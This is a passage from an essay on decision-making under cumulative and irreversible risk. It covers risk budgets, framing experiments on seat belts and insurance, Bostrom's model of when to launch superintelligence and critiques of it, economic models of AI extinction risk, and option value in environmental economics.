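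Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle must be diachronic, meaning that it constrains a person's decisions over time, to give the verdicts its supporters want, and that this takes more structure than the usual formulations have. In the example of the twenty steps, the government would have to declare that the steps belong together, that their combined risk can't exceed 1 percent, and that steps already taken count towards that limit. Limiting the rate of risk isn't enough, since a cap of 0.5 percent a month still allows a 45 percent chance of ruin over ten years.

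Thoma's other claim, which is more awkward for supporters of precaution, is that diachronic principles also invite procrastination, partly because their thresholds are vague. Suppose the limit is "about 1 percent" and each step adds 0.01 percent. After a hundred steps the total is roughly 1 percent, but no single step takes it from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable. Someone who sincerely intends to respect the limit can always take one more step and plan to stop after that. A government could set the limit at exactly 1 percent, but it couldn't explain why 1.01 percent would be so much worse, and it would face pressure to make an exception.

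The other reason is that people ignore bygone risks, the dangers they have already faced and survived. Once a step has gone well, they no longer feel that its 0.5 percent risk counts toward the total.

### Should survival reset the budget?

Suppose a government rejects any programme with a total risk of disaster above 5 percent. It would reject the twenty-step programme, which carries a risk of 9.5 percent. But suppose an earlier government, which had no such limit, has already taken ten of the steps without disaster. The remaining ten carry a risk of 4.9 percent. If the new government counts only the risks ahead, it will approve the second half of a programme it would have rejected at the start, although each step is as dangerous as before.

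There is a good case for counting only future risks. A risk that people have survived can no longer hurt them. If two countries face the same ten steps, with the same odds and the same benefits, it would be strange to tell only one of them to stop because it has already taken ten earlier steps. Counting every past risk could also use up the whole limit on total risk. If nuclear deterrence has carried a 1 percent risk a year, as Hellman estimates, then eighty years of it have carried a total risk of 55 percent. A limit of 1 percent for all time would then rule out every further risk, including a slightly risky attempt to disarm.

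On the other hand, anyone who intends to reset the risk budget after each success has in effect chosen the whole 9.5 percent from the start. With a 1 percent limit and a reset after every two steps, the diachronic rule permits all twenty steps, because each of the ten pairs carries a risk just under the limit. It then achieves no more than the step-by-step rule it was meant to replace. Changes of government make this worse. If each new government allows itself a 1 percent risk for a four-year term, the total risk over a century is 22 percent.

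Survival is weak evidence that the steps are safe. If people start by thinking it equally likely that the steps are harmless and that each carries a 1 percent risk, surviving ten steps lowers their estimate of the next step's risk from 0.5 percent to 0.475 percent.

Past danger doesn't make the next step any worse, as the argument for resetting holds. But a budget limits a whole plan, and the people who set it already knew that they would be alive to reconsider it if things went well. Survival alone is therefore a poor reason to raise the limit. A better reason is finding that the remaining steps are safer or more useful than expected. Someone who simply maximises expected value has no budget to reset, and stops when the next step is no longer worth its risk, regardless of how many steps came before.

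In practice, people may reset their risk budget without any reason for doing so. *The psychology of escalating risk* describes virtual-reality experiments, the main one with 160 participants, in which people walked along a plank that seemed to hang in mid-air. Over repeated opportunities they took more risk while their emotional reactions faded, and the people whose reactions faded most increased their risk-taking fastest. Losing some fear was reasonable because nobody could fall, but it would be dangerous on a real plank.

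### How people judge single and repeated risks

People often disregard risks whose probability falls below some threshold. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a farm-management game in which players could insure against several hazards for $500 each. All the hazards had the same expected loss, just under the premium. When a hazard had a 25 percent chance of costing $1,980, 73 percent of players bought insurance. When it had a 0.2 percent chance of costing $247,500, enough to lose the farm, only 33 percent did.

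Slovic and colleagues thought so few American motorists wore seat belts because they judged the risk one trip at a time. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death is roughly 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33 percent, assuming that accidents are independent. Strictly, adding up the risk over all those trips shouldn't change anyone's mind about seat belts, because the trouble of buckling up also multiplies by 40,000.

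But the lifetime figures did seem to change minds. The researchers randomly gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group (10 percent) expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54 percent in the single-trip group and 78 percent in the lifetime group. However, each set of figures came with a matching message. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so the figures may explain only part of the difference. The study also measured what people expected to do, not what they did afterwards.

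Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, ran a cleaner and much larger test. In their first experiment, 1,076 people started each round with $95 and chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of losing $45. Some were told the risk was 1 percent per play, and others were told the same risk as 26 percent over thirty plays. In the first round, about 58 percent of those shown the 1 percent figure took the certain loss, and the share was 11.7 percentage points higher among those shown the thirty-play figure. In a version about flood insurance with 2,076 people, the difference was 15.2 points and lasted through fifteen rounds, even though people saw after each round whether the loss had happened. But among people who lived in flood-prone areas, it was only 5.7 points.

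The results show that many people's choices depended on which of two equivalent numbers they saw. They don't show which group chose better, since both options in the first experiment cost 45 cents on average and a person could sensibly take either. The money at stake was real, but the researchers picked only about one participant in a hundred to play for it.

People tend to accept more risk when favourable gambles are grouped. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that people sometimes reject a single gamble but accept repeated plays of it, as Samuelson's colleague did. One of their gambles offered an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500, for an average gain of $750. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (2013) gives an acceptance rate of only 45 percent for a single play. But when Redelmeier and Tversky singled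 out one gamble from a larger set, people tended to judge it by itself again. Physicians also chose differently when they considered cases one by one than when they considered the broader picture. A budget may therefore work poorly if it relies on people remembering, at each step, that the step belongs to a series.

People also find it hard to calculate cumulative risk. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, summarise earlier research in which people underestimated cumulative risks on average, though one group may have guessed far too low and another slightly too high. In their own study, they told people that if 4 percent of a community had COVID-19, a dinner for ten carried a 40 percent risk. Adding 4 percent ten times gives that figure, but if infections are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten diners is infected is 33.5 percent.

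Similar mistakes occur when several dangers exist side by side. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes. Humanity has to survive all three, so the chances multiply. If the chances of surviving two of them are 4 and 40 percent, raising the first to 9 percent does more good than raising the second to 80 percent, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.40) rather than 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.80). Across experiments with 2,072 people, participants put too little money into projects against the catastrophes that humanity was least likely to survive.

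A single-gamble analogy can therefore make a danger look too small as well as too large. Comparing the twenty-step programme to one flight with a 0.5 percent chance of crashing understates the danger, because the programme is more like a job that requires twenty such flights. Comparing the programme to one flight with a 9.5 percent chance of crashing gets the total right, but leaves out the option of stopping after two steps and keeping whatever they gained, at a total risk of just under 1 percent.

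## What if refusing to play is dangerous too?

In most of the calculations so far, a player who stopped kept what they already had. Someone who declines a round of Russian roulette, for example, stays in good health. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is different because everyone who might refuse to build it is going to die anyway, most of them within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but they can expect to live only several more months. Surgery might kill them at once or give them many more years in better health.

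### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If a launch kills everybody with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

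(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year of life now, the limit would be 67 percent.

This is the same calculation that applied to roulette and the plane, with a much larger prize. It also implies that a healthy person with 40 good years left should pull the trigger if surviving would bring 60 years instead, because 5/6 × 60 gives an average of 50 years. So the 97 percent limit comes from the 1,400 years and has little to do with illness. The illness matters more when the patient can postpone the operation, because it makes waiting dangerous.

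### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can launch later, after safety work has reduced the risk. Before the launch, people die at a constant hazard rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. The risk from launching at time t is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The expected remaining years of life are

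E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch, which is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

In the model, people should launch at once if the risk is already below p*. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Then p* is 19 percent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. By then about 21 percent of the people alive today have died, but expected lifespan is 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. After that, another year of safety work would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, and another 2.5 percent of the survivors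 would die before the launch.

The formula gives these waits for other starting risks and rates of progress:

| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
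| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| *Risk at which to launch* | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

In the 50 percent row, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at rates in between. When safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves. When it removes 90 percent a year, the risk falls to 1 percent in less than two years, and waiting longer gains little.

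The constant death rate makes these waits too short. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion people, which is less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent. People have about 40 years left on average, but most will die towards the end of that time, so fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the same rule would lengthen the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years and lower the risk at launch to 6 percent. The true wait is somewhat shorter than 20 years because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

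### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

The waits also depend on how people value the years they gain. Bostrom tries discounting, which counts a year of life for less the further away it is. This reduces the value of the distant centuries after a successful launch much more than that of the next few decades. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the wait in the main example grows from 9.4 to about 11 years. Where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

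If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice in that last case is again to launch immediately, and the wait in the main example falls to under seven years. When the improvement is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, someone facing a 50 percent risk that was falling by 10 percent a year should still wait about three and a half years, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that life at all.

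Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. If the choice is between exactly 40 more years and a chance of 1,400, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97 to 93 percent. Someone with these preferences would take the coin flip if winning gave them 102 years instead of 80. That seems reckless by most people's standards, so this risk aversion is mild.

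### Hurrying to capability and then pausing

Safety work probably won't proceed at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has a system capable enough to launch, and researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. In the second, the system exists but people hold it back, so researchers can study it directly and use its abilities to help them. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

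The rule for p* shows why the best pause tends to end when fast progress does. Suppose the system is ready and launching it would carry a 40 percent risk. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for four months, then 50 percent a year for twelve months, then 10 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 2 percent during the first period and above 3.4 percent during the second. After sixteen months, the risk has fallen to 13 percent. Because progress then slows to 10 percent a year, the threshold rises to 19 percent, and it is better to launch. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause also lasts months or a few years.

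He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should move quickly towards capability and slow down just before deployment. The two halves depend on each other. Suppose people could have the system in the last example now, at a 40 percent risk, or in five years, at a 24 percent risk, because earlier safety work had reduced the risk by 10 percent a year. Expected lifespans would be as follows.

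| | With the sixteen-month pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| System ready now | 1,174 years (13% risk) | 840 years (40% risk) |
| System ready in five years | 1,106 years (8% risk) | 948 years (24% risk) |

Hurrying is better if the pause takes place and worse if it doesn't. Bostrom concedes that the pause may be hard to get, since the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or harden into a permanent ban. Someone who finds those warnings convincing has less reason to hurry in the first place. (In a further version of the model, safety tests during the pause supply information, so the best plan is a policy that responds to the results and not a fixed date.)

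All these models have a single moment of launch. Bostrom admits in a footnote that better and better systems may instead spread gradually, but he expects the same considerations to apply. They partly do, because people still die during a delay, and waiting can still make AI safer. However, a gradual process could deliver some of the medical advances before the most dangerous step. If weaker AI or ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the wait in the main example would grow from 9 to 17 years, and people would launch at a risk of 8 percent instead of 19 percent. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify much longer delays. He doubts that near-superintelligent systems would bring them quickly, since new treatments need long trials, but he never estimates how likely such treatments are, even though the paper tries many values for its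 other quantities.

### Whose life is at stake?

Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist. On this view, everybody alive today dying of old age is the same kind of catastrophe as everybody dying at once, only slower. An impersonal view also counts people not yet born, so it treats extinction as far worse than the gradual deaths of everyone now alive. The surgery analogy obscures this difference, because a patient who refuses the operation dies and leaves nothing to save, whereas if humanity refused superintelligence, new generations would still be born.

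In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the person-affecting framing works as a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can always say he was only calculating where one moral view leads, while politicians and AI executives take the result as advice. Bostrom does say in the paper that it supports no particular policy and that he is leaving the impersonal view for later work. Philosophers often, and reasonably, work out one view at a time. But Bostrom writes in the abstract, without any such qualification, that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, and people are most likely to repeat that sentence.

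Häggström's stronger objection is that existing people care about more than their own wellbeing. Bostrom discusses concern only for people alive now, and argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. But no opposing concern offsets concern for people not yet born. Häggström guesses that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would think the question mad. The Australian survey supports him, since half the respondents refused a 1 percent risk for a prize that included 20 more years of life, while Bostrom's rule would allow a 33 percent risk for the 20 years alone.

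Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but a launch would risk everyone's. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's model suggests that people could disagree deeply even if everyone were purely selfish and accepted the same odds. In the main example, a person with 8 years left should want to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk, and a person with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years. A majority that votes to wait also decides for the dying. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least to lose and can't wait for better odds. That is a fair point about who is harmed by delay, but it doesn't give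 the old and the sick a right to risk everyone else's lives.

Bostrom also notes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would then raise average lifespan from 40 years to 42. If nobody knew beforehand who would survive, it would also raise each person's expected lifespan. Few people would call this a successful operation, which suggests that expected years of life are the wrong thing to maximise when the losses are so large.

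### The same choice for humanity as a whole

Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder that can be used to redo the timing calculation on an impersonal view. It compares a state hazard, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, with a step hazard, which comes from moving to a new condition, however fast people move. Here the state hazard is the risk of extinction from pandemics, nuclear war and other threats while people wait, and the step hazard is the risk from the launch itself. Ordinary deaths don't count on this view, because new people replace those who die.

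Let λ be the background extinction rate and A(t) the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. The chance that humanity both lasts until the launch and survives it is e^(−λt)A(t). This is largest when A′/A = λ, that is, when the chance of success is growing by the same percentage each year as the background risk. (The relevant percentage is the growth in the chance of success. The percentage fall in the launch risk is a different and usually much larger number.) If the launch risk falls at the rate r, as in Bostrom's model, people should launch once it has dropped to

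p* = λ/(λ + r).

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent a century, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining launch risk each year, p* is 0.9 percent. With a launch risk that starts at 50 percent, people would wait 38 years instead of the 9 in Bostrom's calculation, and launch at about a twentieth of the risk he accepts there. Even with a background risk of 1 percent a year, which would make the world extremely dangerous, they would wait 17 years, until the launch risk was below 9 percent.

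If the background hazard never falls, refusing forever makes extinction certain eventually, so even a launch with a 99 percent risk is better. But refusing forever can be safer if the hazard fades. In the earlier example, where the fading hazard adds up to an 18 percent risk over all time, someone who cared only about humanity's survival should never launch unless the launch risk could fall below 18 percent.

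Most people probably hold some mixture of the two views. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan for the sake of later generations. In Bostrom's main example, their expected lifespan would fall from 910 to 819 years, but they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. Even modest concern for the future therefore makes a large difference, because near the best launch date for existing people, waiting a few more years reduces their expected lifespan only slightly.

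### When the prize is income

Economists have asked a similar question about growth, and some of their answers are far more cautious. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it, but carries an extinction risk of δ a year. People choose how long to run it and then live with the result. It is worth continuing as long as

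δ × v < 10 percent,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer v rises, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

If δ is 1 percent, people should run the AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common assumption under which wellbeing has an upper limit, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4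 percent. If δ is 2 percent, the average American should switch the AI off at once in either case, because 2 percent of 6 is 12 percent, which is more than 10 percent.

Poorer people have a lower v and more reason to gamble. For someone who consumes half the American average and has the same risk aversion of 2, v is only 2.5. At a risk of 2 percent a year, that person should let the AI run for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent.

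Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how large a one-off extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept to raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With logarithmic utility and a 3 percent discount rate, the limit is 45 percent. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, it is 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to follow, the same planner would accept the faster growth only if humanity had at least 196 years to enjoy it.

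| Model | What success brings | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom, now or never | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones, logarithmic utility, 1% risk a year | 55 times today's consumption | 33% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, 1% risk a year | 1.57 times today's consumption | 4% |
| Growiec and Prettner, logarithmic utility | 30% growth | 45% |
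| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 2 | 30% growth | 0.001% |

The lowest figures depend on an extreme assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people at that level already have more than 99 percent of the most wellbeing money could bring, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's value of six years, the same formula would give a limit of about 16 percent. The direction of their result is convincing, since extra money matters less as people get richer, but 0.28 percent is much too precise to rely on.

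These results differ from Bostrom's mostly in the prize. A person can use only so much money, but an extra century of healthy life may be nearly as valuable as the one before it. Jones recognises this as the main exception to the cautious results. If AI also reduced mortality, the gains would be "in the same units" as the losses, and large extinction risks could become acceptable even to very risk-averse people. Growiec and Prettner reply in effect that the units are not quite the same. They suggest that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity's extinction, because reproduction makes up for individual deaths.

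The economic models also leave out the danger that Bostrom starts from, since both papers' basic comparisons assume that a society without the new AI faces no risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner say that adding a constant background risk would have the same effect as a higher discount rate, provided AI didn't change that risk. If AI reduced it, the gamble would look better, but they think AI might equally well increase it, for instance by helping someone design a deadly pathogen.

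### Famine and the case for surgery

Taleb and colleagues compare accepting genetically modified crops for fear of famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They would presumably say the same about accepting superintelligence for fear of old age. A defender of the crops could answer that a starving country is more like a heart patient than a gambler. Which comparison fits depends on how bad refusing is and whether there is a safer remedy.

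A poor person can get money without playing Russian roulette, and hunger can be reduced without the crops, through food aid, better storage and conventional plant breeding. The retort is a good one where those remedies are enough. Where they fall short, refusing the crops would leave people hungry, and the retort doesn't show that the crops are more dangerous than the hunger. Taleb and colleagues can still say that the world recovers from a famine but not from ruin. That reply only helps if the crops carry a real risk of ruin, which their opponents dispute.

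How bad it would be to refuse superintelligence, and whether there is a safer alternative, depend on whether we consider people alive today or humanity as a whole. Refusing is bad for people alive today, because ageing will kill nearly all of them. The safer alternative for them would be medicine that slows ageing, perhaps developed with the help of narrower AI systems, but nobody knows whether it will come in time. Ageing doesn't threaten humanity as a whole, which has always lived with it. The danger to humanity is extinction from other causes, and people can reduce much of that risk without endangering everyone, for example by cutting nuclear arsenals and preparing for pandemics.

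Even for people alive today, the heart patient is a misleading example, because that patient has only months to live. Whether to operate now or wait a few years for a safer operation depends partly on how fast the patient is getting worse. Less than 1 percent of the world's population dies each year.

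## When is waiting better than either playing or refusing?

In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile because safety work makes the operation less dangerous. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the danger stays the same, if people learn in the meantime how large it is. For example, a surgeon may postpone an operation for a week to see the results of a scan, even though the scan does nothing to improve the patient's heart.

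Suppose a project gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. Going ahead now is worth −1, as with the untested machine. Refusing forever is worth 0, so someone who has only these two choices should refuse. But suppose people can wait for a warning that always comes if the project is dangerous and never comes if it is safe. Waiting reduces the gain by 1. Nine times out of ten they will go ahead and gain 9, and otherwise they will stop and lose nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

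Real warnings are less reliable. If a dangerous project passes the test one time in five, waiting carries a 2 percent chance of losing 100, and its value falls to 6.1. If a dangerous project passes with probability f, waiting and then going ahead after a pass is worth 8.1 − 10f. This is better than refusing as long as f is below 81 percent. Above that, people should refuse even when the project passes.

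| Chance that a dangerous project passes | Value of waiting at a 10% chance of danger | Go now if the chance of danger is below | Refuse if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 1.0% | never |
| 20% | 6.1 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0% | 15% |
| 81% | 0 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 90% | −0.9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In the bottom row the last two columns meet, so there is no level of danger at which waiting is the best choice.

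Such poor tests are useful here only because the loss is no more than ten times the gain. If the loss were 1,000, waiting would beat refusing only if fewer than 8.1 percent of dangerous projects passed. If the loss were a million, the limit would be about one in 12,000. Someone who puts avoiding ruin above everything else would need a perfect test, at least where refusing carries no risk of its own.

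### Land, forests and factories

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year introduced the idea to environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the simplest version, in which someone decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, and its future benefits become known only at the start of the second period.

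Let X be the net benefit of developing in the second period. Someone who learns X before choosing will develop only if X is positive, so they can expect E[max(X, 0)]. Someone who must decide in advance can expect only max(E[X], 0), which is never larger. In the example, X is 9 with a probability of 90 percent and −100 otherwise, so its average is −1.9. The person who decides in advance therefore refuses and gets 0, while the person who learns X first gets 8.1 on average. Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

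Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then calculate as if that value were certain. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk.

In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and has no resale value. It would earn $120 this year, and from next year either $180 or $60 a year forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building it now is worth $320 on average, after subtracting the cost. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the factory would earn $180 a year, the average value today is about $445. The firm should therefore wait, even though building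 now looks profitable. The usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting, as *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already pointed out. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a set price.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the environmental and business versions of option value can differ, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who will wait anyway. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the right to wait to someone who would otherwise have to choose between now and never. In the main example both are 8.1. If the chance of danger is only 2 percent, however, going now is worth 7.8, waiting for the perfect warning 8.82, and waiting without any warning 6.82. The information is then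 worth 2, but the right to wait is worth only about 1. Someone who compared the 2 with the 7.8 would go now, which is a mistake because waiting for the warning is worth more.

So waiting can be better than going ahead even when going ahead is better than refusing. With a perfect warning, this happens whenever the chance of danger is between 1 and 9.1 percent. Heyes and Kapur (2022), in *The Precautionary Principle when Project Implementation Capacity is Congestible*, find the same middle range in a similar model. They identify it with precaution because a planner in that range turns down, for now, a project with a positive expected value. Perrings, in *Reserved Rationality and the Precautionary Principle*, also describes precaution as a step-by-step approach in which the decision maker assumes the worst until evidence shows otherwise. This is much less restrictive than a ban, as long as evidence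 can change the decision maker's mind.

### What waiting needs

If people could undo a dangerous project after losing only 5, going ahead at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is better than waiting. Waiting is better only if the loss would exceed 9. This threshold depends on how much is lost by delaying. People who argue about whether some harm is truly "irreversible" tend to overlook the size of the loss needed to justify waiting. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way.

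Information also has to arrive during the wait. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If no information arrives, people who wait and then go ahead lose 1 to the delay, and their plan is worth −1.9. A moratorium without research or monitoring may end this way, although some dangers come to light without anybody looking for them.

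Waiting helps only if the choice is still open at the end. If there were an even chance of losing the opportunity, waiting would be worth half as much, 4.05. That is still better than refusing, because losing the opportunity leaves people no worse off than refusing it. They would be worse off if they were in danger while waiting, like Bostrom's patients, or if a rival used the delay to launch the project untested.

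Finally, waiting is better than refusing only if people act on bad news. If the test misses one dangerous project in five, people could ignore about three quarters of its warnings about the others before waiting became no better than refusing. But if the loss rose to 1,000, even a perfect test would be useless once people ignored 8.1 percent of its warnings. People may ignore a warning because they have already spent years preparing the project, or because those who would have to cancel it are the ones who gain most from it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note that a regulator may also lose the incentive to follow through as a technology grows.

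### When caution is hard to undo

Waiting sometimes removes an option too, although the example treats it as the choice that keeps every option open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and people could add iron acetate to it. One scientific opinion is that this would save the lake, a second is that the lake will recover anyway, and a third is that it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water counts as −5.

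If the three opinions are equally likely, adding the chemical is worth −9 on average and doing nothing is worth −8. Finding out first which opinion is right would raise the average to about −5.7, because people would then add the chemical only if it worked. But this assumes the lake survives long enough for them to use the answer. If it doesn't, waiting is worth −8, the same as doing nothing.

Both delaying and acting on climate change can have irreversible effects. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the size of the damage is known. But a country that closes its coal plants early and then learns that the damage is small can't get back the money it spent on replacing them. In a 1996 model by the economist Charles Kolstad, polluters can't quickly reverse their investment in controlling emissions, so the prospect of learning more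 is a reason to invest less at first. The Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Option value is consistent with this principle but doesn't automatically support it, because the measures may be irreversible too.

Delay can also cause problems for an organisation that has many decisions to make. Heyes and Kapur consider a planner who can carry out only one project at a time. A postponed project may later compete with a new one, and the planner must then either drop the old project or make the new one wait. This gives the planner a reason to decide earlier, which Heyes and Kapur call "keeping the desk clear". The reason is stronger when future projects are likely to be important, and weaker when they are themselves likely to benefit from delay.

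### When the prospect of learning calls for less caution

For a yes-or-no decision about an irreversible project, the prospect of learning more either raises the value of waiting or leaves it unchanged, and has no effect on the value of going ahead now. When people choose how much of something to use, the prospect of learning could favor using either less or more now. Suppose a food additive may be toxic, the damage depends on the total amount eaten, and a study will report next year. People could eat less now in case the study finds serious harm, or eat freely now because they can stop next year if the news is bad.

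*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition for whether the prospect of learning more raises or lowers the amount people should use today. Let x be that amount, π the probabilities they will assign to the possible dangers once they have learned more, and J(x, π) the best result they can then expect. The slope J_x is the rate at which that result changes as they use more today.

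- If J_x is concave in π, better information calls for a smaller x today.
- If J_x is convex in π, better information calls for a larger x today.

Better information makes people's later beliefs more varied, because good news and bad news each move them further. Averaging a concave function over more varied beliefs gives a lower result, so the last unit used today becomes less attractive; a convex function has the opposite effect.

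In one of Epstein's examples, a firm has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price is a reason to buy fewer machines and stay flexible. If they can't, it is a reason to make the larger commitment and buy more, because a firm without machines couldn't take advantage of a high price.

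Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what the condition means for products like the additive, whose harm accumulates. In their model, people get utility v from their consumption in the second period, after subtracting the damage from what they used in both periods. Two measures of their preferences matter. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier. Better information reduces use today only if

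P > 2A.

Better information has two opposing effects in this model. It lets people adjust their later use to the true danger, so they can expect a better future on average and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future depend more on what they learn, and prudent people hold back to prepare for that. P > 2A is sufficient for the second effect to be larger when the risk is small, when the damage can take only two values, or when v belongs to a commonly used family of utility functions.

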